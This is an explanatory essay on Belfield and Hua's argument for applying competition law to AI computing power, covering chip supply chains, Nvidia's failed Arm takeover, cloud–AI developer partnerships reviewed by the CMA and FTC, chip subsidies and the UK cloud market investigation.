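# "Compute and Antitrust": Belfield and Hua on competition law and the concentration of AI computing power

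## What the essay argues

*Compute and Antitrust*, a short essay by Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua published on Verfassungsblog on 19 August 2022, argued that competition authorities and scholars had hardly looked at the chips and data centres underneath large online platforms. Compute is the hardware and software on which AI systems learn and run: processors, memory, the networks that connect them and the programs that make them work together. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, stops companies from distorting competition in a market, and in the European Union it restrains governments as well. Authorities had fought big computing cases before, against IBM over mainframes in the 1970s and Microsoft over personal computers in the 2000s. More recently, they and the scholars who follow them had turned to the platforms' data, pricing and advertising. The essay covered only compute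 on an industrial scale and expressly left out phones and laptops, a restriction that matters for one of its own figures.

The essay appeared in "Longtermism and the Law", a symposium on the academic law blog Verfassungsblog. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter had opened the series ten days earlier with *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022), which used "legal longtermism" for the view that law and legal institutions ought to protect the far future. The University of Hamburg and the Legal Priorities Project had planned a forum also called "Longtermism and the Law" for June 2022, according to The Faculty Lounge's *Call for Proposals* (2021). Many of the other contributors to the symposium wrote about constitutions, pandemics or duties to future generations, so an essay on chip factories and cloud computing was a slightly unusual inclusion. Like the others, it concerns large stakes, since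 Belfield and Hua thought that AI could transform economies and the balance of power between states if it kept up its pace.

A companion piece, *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), appeared on Verfassungsblog a day before the essay, with Hua as first author. It makes the fuller case for using competition law to influence AI. In a cross-post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hua and Belfield said it was based on a full-length paper they had not yet published. Belfield (2023), also titled *Compute and Antitrust*, is a revision of the essay for a workshop on generative AI and law at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. It keeps the argument and updates the examples after ChatGPT. The title page leaves the second author anonymous, but the conference programme lists both Belfield and Hua.

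### Five stages and four branches of law

Belfield and Hua divide the supply chain for AI computing power into five stages: design; fabrication; assembly, testing and packaging; cloud computing; and the training of large models. A company designs a chip, often with building blocks licensed from a firm such as Arm, in Cambridge. A factory, or "fab", then prints the circuits onto silicon with light, using machines from Veldhoven in the Netherlands. Many fabs are in Hsinchu, Taiwan. Other plants assemble, test and package the chips. Cloud companies install the finished chips in data centres, in towns such as Ashburn, Virginia, and rent out the computing power to AI developers, who use it to train their models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest of the cloud companies known as hyperscalers, dominate only the cloud computing stage, although they also design chips and train models.

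Competition law applies to this chain in four ways. Under merger control, an authority reviews a merger or acquisition and can clear it, attach conditions or block it, depending on whether the deal would create or strengthen a dominant company. The rules on abuse of dominance apply to a company that already has so much market power that it can raise prices or worsen terms without losing its customers to rivals. It may lawfully hold that power but may not use it to shut out competitors. The rules on cartels and other agreements forbid companies to work together to fix prices, divide up markets or hold back production and research. State aid law in the EU generally forbids governments to give support that favours certain companies, unless the European Commission approves it. In 2023 Belfield and Hua gave an example for each area of law: Nvidia's abandoned bid for Arm, an American inquiry into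 Amazon Web Services, possible agreements on security features for AI chips, and the subsidies of the European Chips Act.

### Why compute and not data or talent

Belfield and Hua begin their case for giving compute special attention with its role in AI progress. They follow the common view that the modern boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and argue that it began then because chips had become powerful enough for AI to work well. From 2010 to 2021, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every six months, or grew about a thousandfold every five years. One of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, and the frontier models in the 2023 revision used 55 million times as much.

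Training costs rose too. In 2022 the Verfassungsblog essay estimated that training PaLM, Google's large language model, cost perhaps $17 million. A year later the example was OpenAI's GPT-4, which took perhaps 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and $100 million for compute alone. Most university groups and small companies cannot afford this. However, these figures cover only what the leading developers used, and are not proof that compute was scarcer than the other inputs. Belfield and Hua claim only that compute is one of the key bottlenecks, alongside data and talent.

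Their next premise is that few companies supply compute and new ones can hardly enter the market. In 2022 ASML was the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Only Intel, Samsung and TSMC could manufacture advanced chips, and only TSMC could make the most advanced. A new chip factory cost around $10 billion and took several years to build. TSMC was spending $44 billion on plant and equipment that year, more than Exxon spent. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron held 93 percent of the market for DRAM, the working memory of computers. Three companies led the Western cloud market.

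Belfield and Hua added in 2023 that a new cloud "region", a group of data centres that work together, also cost $10 billion, and that American export controls had raised the barriers further. They also discussed compute partnerships, in which a cloud provider supplies an AI developer with computing power, often along with investment. Examples were OpenAI's deal with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Google. Belfield and Hua worried that the developers' dependence could extend the large technology companies' dominance into a new market.

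This second premise has held up well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes a supply chain with high barriers to entry and often only a few suppliers at each level, and it finds that enforcement in its member countries has been limited so far. None of this breaks the law. An authority can use high concentration to identify where a merger or an exclusive contract could do the most damage, but it still has to show that a particular merger or contract has done damage or would do so.

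The last of the three premises is that a regulator can measure compute, and repair a market in it, more easily than it can with data or talent. This premise is the most distinctive and the easiest to doubt. The value of a dataset depends on its quality, how recent it is, whether anyone else has it, and what uses people have agreed to. Talent is also hard to compare between companies. Compute consists of machines in large buildings, and researchers understand fairly well how an AI system's performance grows with it, so an authority should find it easier to connect a company's stock of chips with its market power.

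Remedies are also harder to apply to researchers and data than to compute. An authority that moved a research team to a rival company could not stop the researchers from resigning, and an order to share data may conflict with privacy law. For compute, Belfield and Hua favour structural remedies, which change who owns what, and access remedies, which make a company let rivals use a key input. They note that authorities tend to avoid behavioural remedies, which are promises about future conduct, because someone has to monitor them. The 2023 paper adds the example of splitting a cloud provider into two companies with similar numbers of data centres, adjusted for quality. An authority could also order a company to give competitors access to manufacturing equipment or chips.

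Belfield and Hua do not work out the details of the split, which is less simple than it sounds. They define compute to include software, so each half of a divided cloud company would need the programs that run its data centres. It would also need a share of the customers and the engineers who maintain those programs, which brings back the problem of transferring talent. A split looks harder still at the fabrication stage, because a good part of TSMC's advantage is presumably know-how that two sets of fabs would not automatically share. Dividing compute "adjusted for quality" would also require a way to work out how many old chips equal one new one.

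### When enforcement is likely to work

The companion essay widens the question from compute to AI development in general. Hua and Belfield call EU competition law a "key lever" for a practical reason: it reaches foreign companies that are active in the EU, American technology giants included, and the authorities have been using it against them. They grant that it could hinder other aims of AI governance as well as help them. Their own concern is whether it will go on working as AI advances, and for this they introduce the term "effective enforceability", meaning how well competition law achieves its objectives. They concentrate on four factors:

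1. The conduct has to fall within the reach of competition law, which it may not do if a state is behind it and can claim immunity.
2. The law, as written and as the courts apply it, has to match what the legislators intended, without gaps or loopholes.
3. Regulators need the independence, resources and expertise to detect an infringement and win the case.
4. The remedy or penalty has to address the harm.

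Hua and Belfield then ask how these factors would change with six features of AI development: the capability of the systems, the speed of progress, the scarcest input, the technical design, the number of developers, and whether those developers are private companies or states. They argue that a single leading developer would be an easier antitrust target, because nobody could seriously dispute its market power, but that its concentrated wealth and control could weaken enforcement. Very capable AI could help a company hide a cartel. A system made of many separate services would be easier to monitor and break up than one unified agent.

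Verfassungsblog's companion essay applies the reasoning about measurement and remedies to the scarcest input. If progress depends above all on large amounts of computing power, an authority can measure the source of market power and can transfer or divide it, which helps with the third and fourth factors respectively. Both tasks are harder if the bottleneck is data or talent.

Competition law can be too slow to keep up with new technology, which may cause forms of harm that existing rules should catch but don't. Cases take years, and by the time a fine arrives, competitors may have left the market and the offender may have earned enough to make the breach worthwhile.

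Hua and Belfield expect competition law to be easier to enforce when compute is a bottleneck and harder to enforce when AI advances quickly, but both conditions can hold in the same industry at once. Suppose they do, and one developer ties up the supply of chips for two years. An authority could easily count those chips and still reach its decision after the developer's rivals had given up. Hua and Belfield change one variable at a time and offer no way to weigh these effects against each other. Their conclusion that enforceability stays strong in many scenarios is therefore a considered judgement, and a reader who expects very fast progress could accept every step of the argument and still be more pessimistic.

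### How many GPUs does Nvidia sell?

The 2022 essay's own market figures are a good test of the claim that compute is easy to measure. The main chip for training AI is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw images, which performs many calculations at once. Belfield and Hua wrote that only three companies provided GPUs: Intel with 62 percent of the market, Nvidia with 20 percent and AMD with 18 percent. The ranking is strange, because AI developers were buying their GPUs mostly from Nvidia.

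The figures come from Jon Peddie Research, a consulting firm that tracks graphics chips. PC Gamer's *Nvidia increased GPU shipments this quarter while AMD and Intel both down* (2021) gives the same three percentages for the third quarter of 2021 and explains that they cover both integrated and discrete graphics. A discrete GPU is a separate chip, while integrated graphics are built into a computer's main processor. Tom's Hardware's *JPR Reports GPU Shipments Show Major Quarterly Drop* attributes Intel's lead to integrated graphics, which run the displays of office laptops and aren't used to train large AI models like PaLM.

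When integrated graphics are excluded, Nvidia moves to first place. For discrete chips in the same quarter, Dow (2021), in *GPU shipments increase year-over-year in Q3*, reported 83 percent for Nvidia and 17 percent for AMD, with no entry for Intel. For early 2022, Dow (2022), in *Q1’22 saw a decline in GPU and PC shipments quarter-to-quarter*, reported 78 percent for Nvidia, 17 for AMD and 4 for Intel. These shares, too, are for GPUs in personal computers. Belfield and Hua set laptops aside at the start but took their GPU shares from a survey of laptops and desktops. Their 2023 version drops the percentages and names the three providers as "Intel, AMD and most importantly NVIDIA".

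The slip would matter in a real case, because European courts treat a market share of half or more as evidence of dominance, except in exceptional circumstances. On the 2022 figures, Intel would be above that threshold and Nvidia far below it. Intel still led the same series in the third quarter of 2025, with 61 percent (Mujtaba 2025, *PC GPU Shipments Increased 2.5% In Q3 2025*). PC graphics shipments also do not move in step with AI. They were 5 percent lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before (Peddie 2026, *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*), whereas AMD's data-centre revenue had more than doubled to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Advisor Perspectives 2026, *Nvidia’s Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In*).

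In market definition, an authority asks which products customers would switch to if the price of one of them rose slightly and stayed up, and it counts only those as a single market. A company's market share can depend heavily on how the market is defined. By the essay's figures, Arm had 37 percent of the market for licensed chip designs as a whole, but 90 percent in some parts of it, such as mobile processors.

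The answer for AI chips also depends on what one counts. Jon Peddie, whose firm produced the PC figures, estimates AI processors separately in *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*. Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, cites industry estimates for high-end data centre chips. The figure in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) is for computing power.

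| What the estimate covers | Period | Nvidia's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC graphics, integrated and discrete | Q3 2021 | 20% | PC Gamer |
| PC graphics, discrete only | Q3 2021 | 83% | Dow |
| PC graphics, integrated and discrete | Q3 2025 | 24% | Mujtaba |
| PC graphics, discrete only | Q2 2025 | 94% | Mujtaba |
| AI processors | around 2025 | 95% | Peddie |
| AI accelerators | August 2026 | about 90% | Advisor Perspectives |
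| High-end AI chips in data centres | November 2026 | about 80% | Koh |
| AI computing power | November 2026 | about 60% | Hindustan Times |

Part of the gap between 60 and 95 percent probably comes from chips such as Google's TPU, which Google designs for its own data centres and whose computing power it also rents to other companies. A count of all AI computing power includes these chips, while a count of chips on open sale omits most of them. Either could be the right way to define the market in law. A developer that can rent TPUs has an alternative to Nvidia, which supports the wider definition. But a company that has built its products on CUDA, Nvidia's programming toolkit, has code tied to Nvidia's hardware and, as Koh explains, would find it a hassle to switch even to cheaper or faster chips. If most customers are in that position, the market is narrower and Nvidia's share of it is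 higher.

Once an authority has settled this, it can start counting chips, which is difficult for outsiders. Most chip companies do not publish exact sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue and estimated prices. The unit of counting can also mislead. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that six million Blackwell GPUs had shipped by October 2025, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. The usual method gives three million. Epoch's model had estimated about 2.5 million.

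Epoch AI compares different makes of chip in "H100-equivalents", dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs therefore count as 2.3 million H100s. The world had around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* still span a factor of about two, and a chip's performance in use can differ from its specification.

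A competition authority would do better than Epoch because it can demand sales records, while Epoch has to estimate sales. It could also use a unit like the H100-equivalent to work out roughly how many old chips equal one new one, and it is hard to imagine a similar unit for datasets or engineers. So Belfield and Hua's claim that compute is easier to measure than the other inputs holds for an authority with these tools. The hard part is deciding, as a legal matter, which chips compete with one another.

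## Merger control and chip subsidies: Nvidia's bid for Arm and the European Chips Act

Merger control and state aid law let an authority step in before a company completes a takeover or a government pays a subsidy, so the authority has to predict harm. Belfield and Hua's main example is Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors also use. Nvidia and SoftBank, the Japanese group that owned Arm, announced the sale on 13 September 2020 for about $40 billion, according to the UK government. They abandoned the deal seventeen months later.

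### What Arm's owner could do to its customers

Arm licenses designs for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run most programs. It also licenses its instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor can carry out. Some customers build a chip around a finished Arm design, while others license only the instruction set and design their own processors. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, noted that people in the industry often called Arm their "Switzerland". As Fortune (2022) explained, SoftBank could keep Arm neutral because it did not compete with any of Arm's customers. Nvidia competed with some of them.

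Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), examined the deal in a report to the government, *NVIDIA* (2021). It considered whether the merged company could use Arm to harm Nvidia's rivals and whether it would profit from doing so. The CMA thought the company could harm them because they had few alternatives to Arm. Arm supplied nearly all the CPU designs for SmartNICs, network cards that take over some of the work of a data centre's main processors. For those main processors, Arm's designs were vital to cloud providers and other companies without access to x86, the instruction set that Intel and AMD use. Nvidia could refuse to license a design to a rival, charge more for it, offer a worse version, or time new designs to suit its own products.

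If Arm refused to license one of Nvidia's rivals, it would lose the licence fee, but Nvidia could win some of that rival's customers. The CMA judged that refusing would probably be profitable overall, particularly in young, growing markets where an early lead is valuable.

Nvidia could also have used its GPUs against competitors. The CMA put Nvidia's share of GPUs for data centres at over 90 percent, a far more useful figure than the 20 percent in Belfield and Hua's 2022 essay. A data centre needs CPUs, GPUs and network cards that work well together. The merged company could have made Nvidia's GPUs run better with its own Arm-based products than with anyone else's, so customers would in effect have had to buy all three from it.

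The FTC also argued that the acquisition would give Nvidia confidential information about its competitors' products. Arm's customers routinely tell Arm about unreleased products because they need its help to design, test and debug them. The European Commission's *Mergers* (2021), which announced an in-depth investigation, adds that customers might become reluctant to share this information, which could harm innovation even if Nvidia never misused it. The Commission also feared that Arm would direct its research towards whatever was most profitable for Nvidia.

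### Nvidia's promises

Nvidia offered the CMA five-year behavioural remedies. It would own Arm but undertake to run it fairly and not to create its own private version of the instruction set. The CMA examined the offer almost line by line.

| What Nvidia offered | Why the CMA doubted it |
|---|---|
| Keep licensing Arm's designs to anyone, with technical support | Rivals could not see other contracts, so they could not tell whether their own terms were reasonable |
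| Give customers early access to new technology | Nvidia could still steer Arm's research, and could learn of new designs before Arm released them |
| Let customers combine Arm designs with any other product | Nvidia could introduce subtle technical obstacles, or make its own products fit better |
| Sign confidentiality agreements | Staff could move between divisions and take their knowledge with them |
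| Appoint a trustee to monitor all this | The trustee would rely on rivals to notice and report breaches, at their own expense |

The CMA considered five years "manifestly short" for an industry with such long development times. A longer term would not have been enough, since the CMA concluded that no behavioural remedy could clearly settle its concerns without an in-depth investigation. These objections go further than Belfield and Hua's remark that authorities dislike the cost of monitoring. Someone would have had to define fair treatment in advance for technology that did not exist yet, and catch breaches that only an engineer inside the company might recognise.

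Nvidia did not offer a structural remedy. The CMA doubted that selling off part of Arm would have worked, because the parts might be hard to separate and could lose the benefits of scale. This is somewhat at odds with Belfield and Hua's view that compute is well suited to structural remedies, but they were thinking of data centres, and Arm's main asset is intellectual property.

Nvidia notified the European Commission of the deal on 8 September 2021 and submitted commitments on 6 October. Belfield and Hua describe these as promises to keep Arm a neutral supplier. The Commission said they addressed only some of its concerns and were too weak to remove its "serious doubts". It did not ask other companies in the market for their opinion of the offer, and it opened an in-depth investigation three weeks after receiving it.

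### How the deal ended

By then the British government had intervened on national security grounds. Some companies and groups told the CMA they feared that American export rules would apply to Arm under an American owner, and that the US government would then decide who could buy British technology. On 16 November 2021 the British government sent the case to a second, in-depth phase on both security and competition grounds, with a deadline of 2 May 2022, according to the CMA's *NVIDIA / Arm merger inquiry*. On 2 December the FTC voted four to nil to sue. It alleged harm in three markets that also appear on the British and European lists: driver-assistance systems, SmartNICs and CPUs for data centres.

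On 8 February 2022 NVIDIA and SoftBank (2022) announced that they had ended the agreement because of "significant regulatory challenges". No authority had made a final decision against the deal. The FTC needed only "reason to believe" that the deal broke the law before suing, the CMA had found a "realistic prospect" of harm, and the Commission had stressed that its investigation did not prejudge the result. The deal might have gone through if the companies had waited for final decisions.

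Belfield and Hua argue that preliminary objections can be enough to stop a merger because most markets for compute are global. A merger usually needs approval in several places, and one refusal would probably stop it everywhere. In their example, only Japan blocks a deal. The companies could try to exclude their Japanese business, but their operations probably serve the whole world or large regions, so there may be no Japanese division to remove.

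Delay alone can also end a merger. The contract often sets a "drop-dead date", after which the parties may withdraw, and an in-depth investigation can outlast that date even when the authority would have approved the deal.

The Arm case is better evidence for the point about delay, since several authorities objected at once and it cannot show what one would have achieved alone. Nvidia warned in August 2021 that approvals were taking longer than expected, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens in-depth investigation into Nvidia takeover of Arm on competition concerns* (2021). The American trial was due to start on 9 August 2022, according to the FTC, almost two years after the deal was announced. An authority can delay a merger whether or not its objection is a good one, so a mistaken investigation could end a harmless merger too.

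The outcome prevented Nvidia from acquiring Arm but did not reduce the market power Nvidia already had. Merger control can stop a company from gaining power through acquisitions, but it is of little use against power the company has built by selling popular chips.

### Is a compute partnership a merger?

Nvidia wanted to buy all of Arm, so merger control clearly applied. The compute partnerships that worried Belfield and Hua in 2023 are harder to classify because the cloud provider does not buy the AI developer.

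British law can apply to such deals because it recognises three levels of control. A company may own a controlling interest in another, determine the other's policy in practice ("de facto control"), or merely have "material influence" over that policy. A move up from one level to the next can count as a merger. In 2024 the CMA also had to find that the target's British turnover exceeded £70 million (raised to £100 million in January 2025), or that the two companies together supplied at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK. The CMA assesses whether a deal harms competition only if it passes these tests, and none of the three main partnerships reached that stage.

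The inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic ended on 27 September 2024. Amazon had invested $4 billion, convertible into non-voting shares, and had become Anthropic's primary cloud provider. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the deal fell below the thresholds for merger review because Anthropic's British turnover was too small and the CMA found no product of which the two companies together supplied 25 percent. The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

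On 19 November 2024, the CMA found that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not give Google material influence over the company. Google had no votes or board seat. It had a right to be consulted on significant business matters, but so did other investors. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) notes that Anthropic bought computing power from both Google and Amazon, and seemed to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on either.

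Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was a closer case. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion since 2019 and had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute. The CMA opened its inquiry in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days with Microsoft's support. On 5 March 2025, the CMA decided in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained de facto control.

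The CMA treated compute as a source of power in its own right. Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI's management, but it could use its supply of compute "to exert a high degree of influence". In January 2025, during the inquiry, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity. It kept a right of first refusal over new capacity, but OpenAI could now build data centres with other partners and so depended less on Microsoft. The CMA relied partly on this change when it found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's policy.

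A finding of material influence would have been enough in 2019, but the CMA saw no reason to investigate because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. By the time OpenAI became important, the four-month limit for challenging the original investment had long passed. Anthropic's case shows a similar problem. The CMA described its models as among the world's leading models, but its UK sales were still below the threshold. Tests based on turnover and market share can miss an AI developer when a cloud provider can most cheaply gain influence over it.

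The law firm Macfarlanes pointed out that the inquiry into Microsoft took 15 months and dealt mainly with jurisdiction. The Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal* reports that the campaign group Foxglove called the CMA "defanged" and linked the decision to the government's call for regulators to help economic growth. In the decision, the CMA wrote that its lack of jurisdiction did not mean that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

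### The FTC's study and the case for separation

The FTC examined the same three partnerships without trying to prove that they were mergers. In January 2024 it used its market-study powers to order Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide information. A year later, the FTC reported that the cloud providers had invested more than $20 billion in all. Its staff set out their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) but did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

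Tech Monitor summarised their three main concerns. The deals could leave other developers short of computing power and engineers. Their terms made it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to change cloud provider or use several at once. They also gave the cloud providers sensitive technical and business information about companies whose models compete with their own. The last concern closely resembles the one about Arm's customers.

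Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, disagreed with part of the staff's report and emphasised what AI could do for innovation, growth and workers' productivity. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined his statement.

Jai Vipra and the economist Anton Korinek have proposed a simpler rule that would keep cloud providers from investing in model developers. Authorities would not have to argue at length over how much influence an investment gives a cloud provider, and providers would have less reason to favour one developer over others.

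The main objection is that new developers need enormous amounts of compute and can rarely afford it. The CMA accepts that partnerships can give them scarce inputs and help them bring models to market sooner. Amazon argues similarly in Silicon UK's *UK Competition Regulator Clears $4bn Amazon Anthropic AI Deal*, saying that its investment helps "to spur entry and competition". Amazon has an obvious interest in this argument, but it is reasonable, since Anthropic competes with Google and Amazon in AI models and grew with money and chips from both.

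Separation would not prevent developers from renting compute, and they could raise money elsewhere. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors that included Thrive Capital and SoftBank. But ChatGPT had already made OpenAI famous, and a young company would find it much harder to raise money. Separation would also leave much of the problem in Microsoft's case unsolved, because exclusive supply gave Microsoft influence that its formal rights as a shareholder did not. A limit on exclusive contracts would address that more directly and still let cloud providers fund new competitors.

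### Chip makers as investors and buyers

Nvidia has become a major investor in AI developers since 2025, and a rule written only for cloud providers might not cover it. Its plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI shrank to a $30 billion stake in early 2026, as Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reported. OpenAI also buys Nvidia's chips, so some of the money may return to Nvidia. The investment could help OpenAI obtain compute, but could also make it less willing to buy from Nvidia's rivals.

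The US Justice Department has taken an interest in two other Nvidia deals. In one, described in Stanciuc (2026), *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a designer of AI chips, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross. The department is examining whether Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid antitrust review.

Britain's CMA has already reviewed a deal of this type, in which Microsoft hired the core team of the AI developer Inflection and gained access to its intellectual property. The CMA decided that this amounted to acquiring a business, but cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 because Inflection had little presence in the UK, according to Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships*. The same reasoning would apply fairly well to Groq. The case also shows that a company can acquire talent in bulk,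 although Belfield and Hua considered talent too mobile for an authority to transfer as a remedy.

In the other deal, Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, outright for $12.9 billion. In October 2026 the Justice Department was asking whether this would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. As it would have with Arm, Nvidia would own something that its competitors and their customers use. How much control Nvidia would gain depends largely on how easily developers could move to another site. A company that has designed its chips around Arm may need years to switch, whereas a developer can copy an open model to a different server in an afternoon, although the developer might lose its audience.

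The law firm Cleary Gottlieb describes a narrower version of the UK's 25 percent merger test, which ties the product or service to the competition concern under review. This would give the CMA less room to claim jurisdiction by choosing an unusual category. Apple and Google, however, now have strategic market status in the UK, so they must report mergers above fairly low thresholds and wait before completing them.

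### State aid for chip factories

Governments can also change who controls compute by paying for new factories. EU state aid law exists partly to stop member states from outbidding one another for the same investment. The European Chips Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, was meant to make it easier to approve aid for chip factories. Belfield and Hua noted in their Verfassungsblog essay that aid could for the first time cover a factory's whole funding gap.

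The funding gap is the difference between what a project costs and what it is expected to earn, both in today's money. If a fab costs €10 billion and its expected earnings are worth €6 billion, the gap is €4 billion, and no private investor would build it. The aid must be necessary, meaning that the company would not have built the fab without it. It must be appropriate, meaning that no other policy would achieve the same result with less distortion. It must also be proportionate, which here means no more than €4 billion.

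In August 2024 the Commission approved a German grant of up to €5 billion toward a fab in Dresden that costs more than €10 billion in total. The owner is ESMC, a joint venture in which TSMC holds 70 percent and Bosch, Infineon and NXP hold 10 percent each. In return for the grant, ESMC must accept orders from any customer, give priority to critical orders during a shortage, and share unexpectedly high profits with the German state. The duty to serve any customer works much like an access remedy, except that the company accepts it in exchange for money and nobody has to prove an abuse first.

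The grant for the Dresden fab may make Europe's chip supply safer, but it does little about the concentration that worries Belfield and Hua. The fab's majority owner is TSMC, already the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, so the grant spreads production across more countries without creating a new competitor. The fab will also make chips mainly for cars and industrial machines, using processes several generations behind those used for the processors that train large AI models.

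## Abuse of dominance: the Amazon Web Services inquiry and later cloud investigations

Unlike merger control, the rules on abuse of dominance can reach power that a company has built by winning customers, but only if the company misuses that power. Belfield and Hua's example, which they covered in one sentence, was an FTC inquiry into Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In their Verfassungsblog essay, they expected the FTC to examine whether AWS could get customers to buy only from it through exclusivity incentives, tying and bundling, or self-preferencing.

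An exclusivity incentive rewards a customer for not buying elsewhere. A cloud provider might cut a retailer's bill by a fifth if the retailer promises to spend $10 million with it over three years, which leaves little of the retailer's cloud budget for other providers. Tying makes one product available only with another. A provider might offer a popular database only to customers who also rent its servers. Bundling sells products together at a lower price. Self-preferencing means favouring one's own products over those of rivals who depend on the same platform. Many software companies sell programs that run on AWS, and AWS sells competing programs, which it could list more prominently in its online catalogue.

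The law article *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* examines the dangers of tying, exclusive dealing and refusal to deal in the AI supply chain. For example, a cloud provider that develops its own models could refuse to rent chips to a competing developer. The article also proposes antitrust reforms, because the companies that already control what AI depends on could otherwise win the AI market without having the best AI.

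None of this conduct is automatically unlawful. Companies use discounts to compete, and a bundle may be cheaper to supply. An authority would also have to show that AWS was dominant. By the essay's figures, AWS had 32 percent of the cloud market, well below the 50 percent at which European courts usually infer dominance.

### Two American inquiries with no known result

Bass, McLaughlin and Nix (2019), citing anonymous sources, reported in *Amazon Faces Widening U.S. Antitrust Scrutiny in Cloud Business* that FTC investigators had been asking software companies about AWS's practices. Belfield and Hua still treated the inquiry as ongoing in 2022 and 2023, but it has led to no known charges over the cloud business. The FTC's September 2023 lawsuit against Amazon concerned its online shop and marketplace instead.

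The FTC also asked the public for information about cloud computing in 2023. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) lists this request among a series of official studies, including ones from Congress, Britain, France, the Netherlands and Japan, and describes the market's problems as well understood by now. In late 2024 the press reported a broad FTC inquiry into Microsoft that covered its cloud business and software licences. That inquiry has no known result either. Two years later, American technology managers were still calling for regulators to step in, according to Woollacott's *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (2026). In the survey she describes, they said they chose Azure, Microsoft's cloud, mainly to avoid extra fees.

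The AWS inquiry never became a case and produced no findings, so it is not evidence of whether the law on abuse of dominance works for compute. British and European authorities have since taken their investigations of cloud computing much further, but mostly under laws that do not require them to prove an abuse.

### What the British investigation found

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began studying the cloud market in October 2022 and referred it to the CMA on 5 October 2023, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*. In a market investigation, the CMA examines whether a feature of a market harms competition, and it can find harm even if every company has obeyed the law.

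The CMA issued its final decision on 31 July 2025. Its summary, *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), separates infrastructure services, such as raw processing and storage, from platform services, which customers use to build and run applications. In 2024 AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of infrastructure services in the UK and the European Economic Area, and Google had 5 to 10 percent. Platform services were less concentrated, with Microsoft at 20 to 30 percent and AWS at 10 to 20 percent, but many of the smaller platform companies rent infrastructure from the large ones.

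Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of all the companies' market shares, a sum known as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal companies score 100. Belfield and Hua's global shares of 32 percent for AWS, 21 for Azure and 8 for Google give 1,024 + 441 + 64, or 1,529. The remaining 39 percent would add at most 305 if no other company was larger than Google, so the global index was between 1,529 and 1,834. In the CMA's infrastructure market, two companies have at least 30 percent each, so they alone contribute at least 1,800. At 40 percent each, they would contribute 3,200.

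Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is highly concentrated, and the agencies presume that a merger there is harmful if it adds more than 100 points. The index helps an authority decide which mergers to examine closely. A high score does not prove dominance, since five companies with 20 percent each score 2,000 and none dominates. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) raised a similar objection to the CMA's provisional findings, arguing that concentration is not a reliable proxy for harm to competition.

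Besides market shares, the CMA considered profits and barriers to entry. For several years AWS and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital. New competitors would normally erode such returns, but building data centres takes a great deal of money that a failed entrant cannot recover, and large providers have lower average costs. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that prices 5 percent above those of a competitive market would cost them about £500 million a year.

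Fewer than 1 percent of customers change provider each year. One reason is egress fees, which a provider charges for moving data out of its cloud. These fees most affect smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. Switching is also technically difficult because each provider's services have their own features and interfaces, so a company that leaves may have to rewrite its applications and retrain its staff. The low switching rate could also reflect satisfaction, since many customers told the CMA that they valued the quality of their current services. But many also thought the costs of moving, or of using several clouds, outweighed the benefits.

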